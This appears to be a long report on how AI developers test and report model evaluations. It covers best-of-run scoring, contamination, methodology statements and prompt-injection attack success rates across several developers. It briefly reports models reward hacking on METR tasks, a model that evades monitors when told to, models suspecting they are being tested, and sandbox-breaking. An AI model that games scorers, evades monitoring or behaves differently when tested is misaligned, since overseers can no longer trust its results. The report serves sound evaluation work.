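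The case is less clear in the original documents. In the RE-Bench section of its system card, Anthropic gives a numerical score only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.2386) and shows the older model's result in a chart. Anthropic used a modified version of four tasks and warned that differences in infrastructure made its results "not directly comparable" to METR's.

METR also calculated its scores differently from Anthropic, which reported an average. For a given time budget, METR makes several shorter runs and keeps the best one, according to its report on DeepSeek-V3. That model's four-hour result was the best of eight half-hour runs, and run lengths varied by model. If single runs averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the best of eight would average about 0.5 even with no improvement in elicitation. The scoring method alone could explain a gap of this size, though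 nobody has shown that it does.

The critic behind AI Lab Watch partly acknowledged this. A longer post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, calls METR's reporting of results complicated and says the author had not investigated it. It also notes that Anthropic ran one task only four times, even though results varied a lot between runs. The shorter post makes the same comparison without the caveat about METR and says the author assumes worse elicitation is the cause. Anthropic's elicitation may well have been weaker, but the difference between 0.51 and 0.21 doesn't measure how much weaker it was.

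Both the models and the test have since changed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published logs, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a success rate of 0.97 over the seven tasks. This pass rate can't be compared with 0.21 or 0.51, but developers can no longer cite low RE-Bench scores as evidence that their best models are harmless. Anthropic has also given outsiders more access. When METR reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review and samples of the underlying test data.

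### What disclosure, held-out tests and outside runs can fix

No single remedy works for every problem. In the table, "disclosure" means the developer publishes its full method and all its results. An "outside run" means another party repeats the same public test on the same version of the system.

| Problem | Disclosure | Held-out test | Outside run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tests to report | Removes it | No effect | Only if the outsider chooses the tests |
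| Best of several runs | Removes it | Removes it, if run only once | Removes it, unless the developer can withdraw results |
| Tuning to public items | Reveals it | Mostly removes it | No effect |
| Contamination | Reveals it only if the developer knows | Removes it | No effect |
| Flawed scorer | Helps others find it | No effect with the same scorer | No effect with the same scorer |
| Favourable comparison | Reveals it | No effect | Removes it, if every model gets equal effort |
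| Weak attacker or elicitation | Partly reveals it | No effect | Reduces it, if the outsider tries harder |

Disclosure works best against selective reporting, because it supplies the missing results. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result and limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. Having outsiders run the test does not by itself prevent selective reporting. Outsiders ran Chatbot Arena and ordinary users cast the votes, but developers could still choose which result to publish.

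The most useful remedy for tuning and contamination is a held-out test, whose items the developer has not seen. Testers can apply the same principle to their own work, as METR did when it adjusted its harness for DeepSeek-V3 on one set of tasks and took its main measurements on a separate set of 83. Anthropic had expert partners write new hacking challenges for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and says these were certain to be absent from the training data. New challenges protect against memorization, but a developer that keeps reusing the same private ones can still tune to them. Tests based on real incidents don't stay new for long either, because reports about the incidents soon become training data for the next models.

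A flawed scorer is the problem that outside testers are most likely to repeat. Peng and colleagues used EVMbench's tasks and grading method, so any faulty entries affected their results too. They checked the automatic judge and found it 99.2% accurate, but the judge only decides whether an agent's report matches the answer key. Even a perfect judge would reward an agent for matching a wrong answer. Experts had to read the code to find the four invalid entries, and they could do so within two weeks of the launch because OpenAI had published the tasks. OpenZeppelin proposes that benchmarks include a working demonstration of every vulnerability and a procedure for disputing entries.

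Weak elicitation is the hardest problem to rule out. If an outsider gets a higher score from the same model, the developer's attempt was too weak, but a matching score may mean that both made the same mistakes. METR found that a better harness significantly improved DeepSeek-V3's performance, and warned that no one can prove that further improvement is impossible.

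## What a methodology statement should disclose

Some people would accept a developer-run score if the developer published a methodology statement, which explains what it tested, how, with what budget, and how uncertain the result is. The developer would still know the model best and be able to test it before release, but readers would no longer have to take its choices on trust.

Medicine already has rules of this kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the CONSORT guidelines, which list what a clinical trial report should contain, as an example for AI developers to learn from. It also warns that a report can meet the STREAM standard in full even if the test behind it is badly flawed, because the standard covers only the reporting. Someone still has to use the disclosed details to check the test for flaws.

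### Six proposals

The draft guidance that CAISI released in January 2026 has the number NIST AI 800-2. The comment period ended on March 31, and there seems to be no final version yet. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of its reporting practices, such as publishing results for each test item as well as averages. NIST has since released drafts on related subjects. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, offer templates for developers, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a comment period that runs until February 22. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that AI gives a person.)

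The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced it in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), together with a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute. That post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appeared on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) and sets out general principles for anyone who tests AI.

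The most detailed proposal is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, and readers can give a report one point, half a point or none on each. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three developers' reports. *EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), instead proposes a short card that developers can fill in quickly and display wherever people download or use the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is the newest proposal from a developer. OpenAI wrote it for outside testers, but its advice applies just as well to a developer's own tests.

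| Proposal | Covers | Notable requests | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Item-level results, transcripts, carefully qualified claims | Other kinds of test |
| Network's best practice | Automated tests by outside evaluators | A record of every setting tried; separate items for tuning and scoring | Attack tests, agent tests, interpretation |
| Canadian principles | All evaluations | Conflicts of interest; different detail for different audiences | Detailed criteria |
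| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Thresholds, grader checks, human comparison scores | Attack tests, quality of the test itself |
| EvalCards | All benchmarks | The ability each benchmark measures; a safety section | Error bars, number of runs, harness |
| OpenAI's playbook | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | A set-up that fits the claim; checks for cheating | Error bars, discarded runs, conflicts of interest |

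OpenAI's entry in the last column refers to the list of recommended details at the end of its playbook. None of the six proposals is designed for a developer's own prompt-injection score. The network's document excludes such a score both because the test attacks the system and because the system is an agent. A methodology statement for this kind of test therefore has to combine several proposals.

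### Matching the set-up to the claim

OpenAI divides the claims that a test can support into three types, each of which needs a different set-up.

A capability claim is about what a system can do at its best, so the tester should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound. The harness can also affect performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts, so a test without this feature would have understated what the model can do.

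Capability scores can also be too high. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking (exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer). Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could misjudge the time horizon by about a factor of two.

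A comparison claim is about which of several systems does better under the same conditions. The tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness for all the systems or a small set chosen in advance. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again. A shared harness may suit some systems better than others, so a comparison score shouldn't be used to estimate what each system can do at its best.

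A claim about how well safeguards withstand attack requires testing them against the strongest credible attack from the relevant kind of adversary, within a stated budget. In UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, experts built their own harness and found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts could have missed it. OpenAI says too large a budget can also mislead, by making a problem look more likely or more severe than it would be in practice.

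Problems arise when a developer uses a score from one set-up to support a different claim. For example, running a fixed list of attacks against five models can show which model did best on that list, but not that it is safe from a skilled attacker.

### What to disclose, and why

Together, the proposals support a list of twelve items. Some items come from only one or two proposals, and the item on runs calls for more disclosure than most of the proposals do.

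1. **The claim.** The developer should state what the score is supposed to show and which result would change its mind. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether it chose that threshold before or after the test, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be fitted to the result.

2. **Exact versions and dates.** Readers need to know which model, test release and code the developer used, in enough detail to pin the version, and whether customers get the same model. If not, McCaslin and colleagues want an estimate of the difference in ability. The network also wants the name of the company that hosted the model, because hosts can serve one model with different capabilities.

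3. **Safeguards, on and off.** A score with safeguards on describes the product, while a score with them off shows what could happen if someone gets past them. Removing safeguards can itself weaken a model. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without.

4. **Harness and tools.** This item includes prompts, tools, memory, retries and settings such as reasoning effort. Another tester needs these details to repeat the result, and a customer needs them to see whether the test resembles their own use.

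5. **The attacker and the budget.** The developer should say whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, how skilled the attackers were, and how much time, money and computing they had. A low attack success rate means little if the attacker had one afternoon.

6. **The test items and their public status.** Readers should learn how many items there were, who wrote them and when, and whether they were public. If the developer used only part of a test, it should explain how it chose that part. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a sample item and a note on whether it is typical, since a single easy or hard example would mislead.

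7. **The scorer and human checks.** If a language model did the grading, the developer should name it, describe its instructions and report how often humans agreed with it. Somebody should also read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or knew about the test. When Apollo, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, so the good result is less reassuring than it looks.

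8. **Attempts.** The developer should give the number of attempts per item and say whether the rate counts attempts or items. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, which many criminals could afford.

9. **Exclusions.** Developers drop items for good reasons, such as a tool that crashed, but dropping failures can also improve a score. The statement should give the number and the reasons, and should say how many tasks the model refused.

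10. **All runs made.** STREAM has a criterion for the number of runs behind the published figure, which doesn't reveal runs that the developer discarded. The network asks testers to record every setting they tried or abandoned, and why. Publishing a summary of that record would let readers judge how much selection went into the score.

11. **Uncertainty.** A score needs an error range, the confidence level and an explanation of what the range covers.

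12. **Conflicts of interest.** ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. In a developer-run test the main conflict is obvious, but readers may not know that the developer also helped write the benchmark or paid the graders.

A list this long has drawbacks. Dhar and colleagues argue that small developers lack the time for lengthy documents and that most readers can't follow them, so their card contains only the essentials. Developers use it to report whatever tests they ran, not a complete set. That is reasonable for a small open model, but for a security claim it leaves out most of what a reader would need. A developer could publish the full statement with the card as its summary.

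### Accuracy on these items and on similar ones

An error range can describe a system's benchmark accuracy or its generalized accuracy, a distinction made in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well the system does on the exact items in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items of the same kind that the test could have included.

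ISED gives an example of how uncertain a score can be. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for similar questions runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may therefore be no better. Even if the rival correctly answered every question the first model did, plus four more, a standard significance test would give p = 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The distinction also applies to attack success rates. Suppose a prompt-injection test has n = 120 scenarios with K = 10 attempts each, and that 24 of the 1,200 attempts succeed, a rate of 2%. The successes fall in nine scenarios, which have 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 6 of them. In simplified form, the two standard errors are

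these scenarios: √(w / (n × K))

similar scenarios: √((b + w / K) / n)

Here w is the average variance between attempts on the same scenario, and b is the variance in the true success rate across scenarios. In this example w is about 0.0141 and b about 0.0056. For these scenarios, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points and the 95% interval is roughly 1.3% to 2.7%. For similar scenarios, the standard error is 0.76 points and the interval is roughly 0.5% to 3.5%.

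More attempts help mainly with the first question. With 1,000 attempts per scenario, the standard error for these scenarios would almost vanish, but the standard error for similar scenarios would fall only from 0.76 to 0.68. To reduce it much further, the developer would need more scenarios.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method often gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it depends on more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that its model leads on a benchmark, even though that lead may not extend beyond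 the test.

The Princeton researchers also want reports to show how much results on each task vary from run to run, because predictable failures are easier to fix. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly.

Generalized accuracy rests on the assumption that future items resemble those in the test, but in security an attacker can look for ones that don't.

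### A filled-in statement

The statement below is for TernMail, an imaginary email assistant, and uses the figures from the example above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its filter on, TernMail resists most prewritten prompt injections in email. The test does not cover attackers who revise their attacks. Before testing, the company set a limit for release of 5% of attempts. |
| Versions and dates | TernMail 2.3, build of October 9, 2026, the same build that customers received on November 2. Test release 1.4. Final run on October 14. |
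| Safeguards | Refusal training, plus a filter on incoming text. The company tested with the filter on and off. Refusal training stayed on throughout. |
| Harness and tools | The product's own harness, with tools to search, read and send email. Default reasoning setting, at most 40 steps per task. |
| Attacker and budget | Fixed attacks. A contractor spent 80 hours preparing them and saw no results. |
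| Test items | 124 scenarios: 84 public since 2025 and 40 private. The staff who train the model and filter have not seen the private ones. |
| Scorer and human checks | Software checks whether the agent carried out the harmful action, whether or not it told the user. Two reviewers confirmed all 24 successes with the filter on. They also read 200 random failures and found one success that the software had missed. The score does not include it. |
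| Attempts | Ten per scenario, each a fresh start with the same attack. |
| Results | Filter on: 24 of 1,200 attempts (2.0%), in 9 of 120 scenarios (7.5%). These were 4 of 80 public scenarios and 5 of 40 private ones. Filter off: 96 of 1,200 attempts (8.0%), in 27 of 120 scenarios (22.5%). |
| Exclusions | Four public scenarios, because the simulated mail server crashed. |
| All runs made | Two full runs. The first, on October 6, used an earlier filter and gave 2.5%. The company saw that result before it finished the filter. Eleven shorter runs used 60 other scenarios. |
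| Uncertainty | 95% intervals with the filter on. Per attempt: 1.3% to 2.7% for these scenarios, 0.5% to 3.5% for similar ones. Per scenario: 4.0% to 13.6% for similar ones. |
| Conflicts of interest | The company sells TernMail, ran the test and paid the contractor a fixed fee. |
| Withheld | The attack texts and private scenarios. A government testing institute has copies and confirms that they match this description. |

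A reader can learn a lot from this without seeing the attacks. They worked in 12.5% of the private scenarios and 5% of the public ones. The company may have tuned its filter to the public scenarios, but with only nine affected scenarios in total, the difference could also be chance.

The human check is more worrying because it found one missed success in 200 apparent failures. If that proportion holds, the scorer missed about six among all 1,176, which would raise the success rate from 2.0% to 2.5%. But the sample is small, and the true number could plausibly be as high as 32, for a rate of 4.7%. When attacks rarely succeed, even a very accurate scorer can miss as many successes as it finds, so reviewers need to read a large sample of the apparent failures.

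The exclusions matter too, because if every attempt in the four missing scenarios had succeeded, the rate would be 5.2%, just above the company's limit for release. That is unlikely, but the company could check by repairing the mail server and rerunning those scenarios.

### What may be withheld, and from whom

Full disclosure would sometimes be harmful. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: hazardous data (such as questions about weapons), details of successful attacks, and test items that could end up in training data. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the system's developers. The table applies these distinctions to an outside test.

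| Material | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, versions, attempts, exclusions, uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successful attacks | General description | Yes, under controls | Yes, to fix the weaknesses |
| Hazardous questions and answers | How the testers made and checked them | Yes, after vetting | Only if it needs them |
| Private test items | Description and perhaps an invented example | Yes | No, if the testers want to use them again |

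A developer that runs its own test already has all the information about it, so the only choice is what to give the public and trusted bodies. To keep developers from using secrecy as an excuse, McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer may omit a sensitive detail without losing credit under STREAM if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's confirmation in the report. Redaction can also be partial. In one of their sample texts, the developer blacks out the dangerous parts of a question and its answer, but gives the approximate length of the longer passages missing from the answer and says how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

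If the items stay private, however, outsiders can't find errors like the invalid entries in EVMbench from a description alone. ISED suggests publishing part of a test and holding the rest back. Outsiders can then check the public part for errors, while the private part gives at least one uncontaminated score. People still disagree about how much to hold back, but ISED thinks it has to be a large share because developers can use published items to generate similar training data.

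Developers have much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, the size of the budget and the number of discarded runs. These figures don't help an attacker much, and they are often what a reader most needs.

### Unreported runs and registration in advance

Readers can't tell from a methodology statement alone whether it is true or complete. If TernMail's maker had made ten full runs and listed only two, its statement would look the same. As the earlier example of ten runs showed, publishing only the lowest result can roughly halve the reported attack success rate. A false statement is riskier for the company than silence, since an employee might expose it.

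Even an honest company has to decide what counts as a run. The network recommends starting with small runs to find bugs and labelling each log as debugging, development or final. This is good practice, but a team that gets a bad result can easily persuade itself that the run was only for debugging. The label is much more reliable if the team assigns it before seeing the result.

Registration extends this idea to the whole test. The developer would write down the model version, test release, number of attempts, scoring rule, grounds for exclusion and threshold, and deposit the plan with an outside body before testing. The network calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say whether they registered the conditions that would disprove their conclusions. CAISI similarly committed in advance to the tests it would run on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

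This would make it harder for a developer to quietly switch from successes per scenario to successes per attempt, drop awkward items or move the threshold. If the outside body published every plan, readers could also see when a result was missing. Developers would still need room to fix real bugs, so the rules should allow changes to the plan as long as the report lists them.

Registration is weaker against unreported runs, because a developer can run a public test privately, improve the system or wait for a lucky result, and register the test only when it expects to do well. Benchmark runs are quick and leave no trace outside the company. The outside body could prevent this by releasing new test items only after the developer has registered its plan and named a fixed version of its system, but the developer would then depend on an outsider for part of the test.

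## What developers' reports disclose now

Two studies found large gaps in voluntary disclosure of the basic settings that another tester needs to repeat a published score. One counted the missing details in thousands of public results, though its count probably overstates the problem. The other closely graded three developers' reports.

### Missing details in public results

*Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation. The researchers took results from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that collects them from common testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. They matched different names for the same model and added benchmark descriptions that a language model had compiled from papers and code repositories. They left a field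 blank if they found no published value for it.

The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The researchers checked each one for the minimum details needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are only the temperature and the maximum output length. Agent tests also need the harness, the test plan and the test limits. At least one of these details was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and the limits were always missing.

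Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained 0.0%.

These figures describe a database, and a blank there doesn't prove that the developer didn't disclose the setting. The developer may have reported it in a long document, and nobody copied it into the database. An average of exactly zero makes this more likely, since it could mean that contributors entered only the developers' scores.

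The study's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar weakness. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information the researchers wanted, equivalent to three of 28 fields. But they had compiled descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no description.

The study also found that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers can seldom compare a developer's score with anyone else's. Separate organizations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of them. Across all the pairs with more than one reporter, the share with a difference that large was only 7.2%.

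Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results in the database, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmark results. The low share for safety suggests that the database includes few of the many private safety tests in system cards, because only developers can report those results.

### Three reports compared with STREAM

The closer study, from October 2025, is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* It compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published that August. The developers could not have written their reports to fit STREAM, because all three came out before it.

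STREAM has 23 criteria, counting alternatives such as human or automated grading as one. At least one report fully met eight of them, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19.

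The developers often left out different things. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave error ranges but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no error ranges. For 16 of the 23 criteria, a developer can't easily argue that disclosure is impractical, because a competitor has already disclosed at least part of the information.

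The seven unmet criteria include some of the most useful ones. None of the companies published a sample question, described its elicitation in full or said exactly what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple recall or planning.

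Missing context can also hide a real change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. It had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the version it used, but not warned that it might be too easy to separate the two models. (SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.)

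Google DeepMind's report left out human performance and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When the researchers added experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

The three researchers graded the reports against STREAM, a standard they had helped write. They sent their grades to the companies for comment and acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of them. They had also chosen companies with unusually detailed reports, while some other developers had published no report for their main models.

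Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since, and the 2025 grades may not hold for the much longer system cards of 2026. But at least one gap has lasted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which reviews Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi agrees that the model did not cross the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what score would have crossed it.

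### Prompt-injection figures in spring 2026

STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four large developers had published about prompt injection by the end of May 2026 and found that no two had measured the same thing.

| Developer and product | Test | Attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Four settings, including a browser test with 129 scenarios | In the browser test, adapted to the model, with ten attempts per scenario | Browser: 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
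| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One setting, connectors (links to outside services) | Already known | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | None published | A claim of stronger resistance, without a number |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | The public AgentDojo benchmark | From the benchmark | 17.6% succeeded without the defences, 1.75% with them |

Meta's figures are for a set of filters that developers can place around a model, so they don't measure how well any Meta model resists attack by itself.

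Anthropic's and OpenAI's attack results don't support a direct ranking, because the companies tested different products in different ways. If 0.963 is the share of attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted, then 3.7% succeeded, less than an eighth of Anthropic's 31.5%. But OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while Anthropic had professional attackers adapt theirs and kept only scenarios in which the model was certain to see the attack.

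Anthropic's own results vary widely with these choices. Without safeguards, single attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, 7.03% in the coding test, 7.14% in computer use and 31.5% in the browser. GPT-5.5's implied 3.7% falls within that range. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied even more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in one coding environment, but that 200 attempts on a system with a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of at least one success.

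In July, Anthropic ran one set of Gray Swan's attacks against both models. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, which reverses the order of the spring figures. The result is not independent, because Anthropic was testing a competitor. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and reached its competitors' models through their public services, where safeguards may have been on. That difference would have favoured OpenAI.

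Buyers also need to know which of Anthropic's two browser figures applies to them. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% describes Anthropic's own products with all their protections. A company that builds an agent on the bare model doesn't get those protections, so the 31.5% figure is more relevant, though the company's own tools and data would change the result.

### Changes by autumn

OpenAI now publishes much more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the prompt-injection results that OpenAI added in August to its system card for the GPT-5.6 models. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. About 0.05% of direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the Terra variant and 2.94% on the Luna variant.

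The three variants rank in the opposite order to OpenAI's figures when tested with Gray Swan's attacks. In Anthropic's July run, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A customer who relied on OpenAI's figures to choose the most robust variant would have chosen Luna, which did worst on Gray Swan's test.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra reports results from OpenAI's own test and from Gray Swan's. On OpenAI's test, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra, an eighteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold drop. The tests count attempts differently, which may explain some of the gap between the two drops. Another likely cause is that OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red and then uses GPT-Red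 to test them.

Astra's 8.5% is also hard to compare with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, because the two companies used different sets of Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both sets, and its score was about a third higher on OpenAI's. Astra's score is more than four times Opus 5's, even though Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on. Opus 5 is therefore probably more robust against this kind of attack, but one model tested on both sets is a weak basis for adjusting the scores.

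Readers can't always follow one test from one system card to the next either. OpenAI has dropped the connectors test on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, and it warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. In July, Anthropic again reported 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but its figure with safeguards fell from 0.5% to 0.08%, or from about six successful attempts in 1,290 to one. The model had the same name, so Anthropic most likely tested it with stronger protections, which it calls auto mode.

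In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the system under test again. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, and the prompt-injection tests now include this handover. The results are closer to what customers experience, but they no longer describe a single model. Opus 4.8 had the worst browser score in the July card when tested without safeguards, so the handover could in principle make the combined system look less robust than Fable 5.1 is alone.

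VentureBeat's findings describe Google's and Meta's reporting in the spring, which may have changed since. Anthropic's July chart includes a model from each company. Meta's Muse Spark scored 16.5% within 15 attempts, the best result on the chart for any model that Anthropic didn't make. Anthropic cautions that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because Gray Swan's competitors had developed some of the attacks against that model.

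### The penalty for candid reporting

A developer that publishes a hard test can look worse than one that publishes an easy test or none. Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest prompt-injection figure that any of the four developers published in the spring, so a buyer who compared only the numbers would have ranked Anthropic last, even though its report was the most detailed.

Press coverage can add to the penalty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model did best in a Gray Swan test, in which attackers succeeded against some competitors up to 92% of the time. The rest of the headline says that Opus 4.5 falls to strong attacks "alarmingly often". When Opus 5 reached zero in the browser test, though only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem.

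Two headlines don't show that the penalty changes what developers do, and some evidence suggests it doesn't stop them from disclosing unfavourable results. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding, and the company kept publishing the browser test. OpenAI lists among its main findings on Astra that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

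Disclosure can also benefit the developer. VentureBeat treated the 31.5% as a point in Anthropic's favour, and a developer with a robust model gains from a hard test if it publishes its competitors' scores alongside its own, as Anthropic did in July. Developers whose models would do badly have the strongest incentive to withhold their scores, which are the ones buyers most need to see.

Buyers could reverse this incentive by assuming the worst about any missing score. Every developer except the one with the worst result would then gain by publishing. The EvalEval Coalition says, more mildly, that silence about a safety benchmark "is itself information", and VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any use without a published rate as untested. But a developer can avoid the penalty by publishing a score from an easy test. OpenAI's 0.963 was a real result, but buyers could learn little from it about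 how GPT-5.5 would withstand an attacker who adapts. Penalizing silence therefore works only if buyers also ask how hard the test was, or if someone runs the same test on every product under equal conditions.

### Why developers leave things out

Developers also leave out information for reasons other than looking good. Anthropic gave some of these reasons to Claude Mythos 5 when it asked the model to compare a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment section with its internal discussions. It said it did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing its systems or publish claims it couldn't support.

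Anthropic's model Mythos 5 replied that the draft section was honest but had two main shortfalls. The draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and it understated how often Opus 5 makes confident claims and later retracts them. Anthropic revised the section. A company's own model is a weak substitute for an outside reviewer, but this review exposed omissions that readers could not have detected.

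Hazards and trade secrets may explain some of the gaps that the STREAM comparison found, such as missing sample questions and elicitation details, but they don't justify omitting a temperature setting or an error range. Where details are sensitive, developers could often use the partial redaction and outside confirmation that STREAM already allows.

Stating in advance which results would change a conclusion is harder, because developers weigh many kinds of evidence together and a rigid threshold might force a bad decision. The researchers therefore ask only for an indicative set of results, which the developer could revise as it learns more. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so publishing them should take little extra work.

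Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI gave the same reason for dropping its connectors test. Such a test can no longer separate good models from better ones, but it can still reveal a decline, as when the connectors score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If developers ran the old test once more alongside its replacement, readers could link the two series of scores.

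Some results are missing because the developer judged the work unnecessary or hadn't finished it. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that are less capable than ones it has already assessed. The company was still setting up the live attack contest that earlier cards included, so its July card lacks those results, which it promised to add later. OpenAI's Astra card, for example, records updates in a dated log at the top. The log shows that the company corrected its health scores after finding a misconfigured test and removed a chart it considered confusing.

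## What makes an outside test of a fixed version reproducible

Even a candid system card covers only what the developer knows and chooses to report. Some critics therefore want someone outside the company to rerun the test behind any score that matters, on an exactly identified version of the system. A rerun can show whether the result came from a lucky run, an unreported setting or a mistake. If the exact version isn't known and the second attack success rate is twice the first, the developer can reply that the system changed between the tests, and nobody can prove otherwise.

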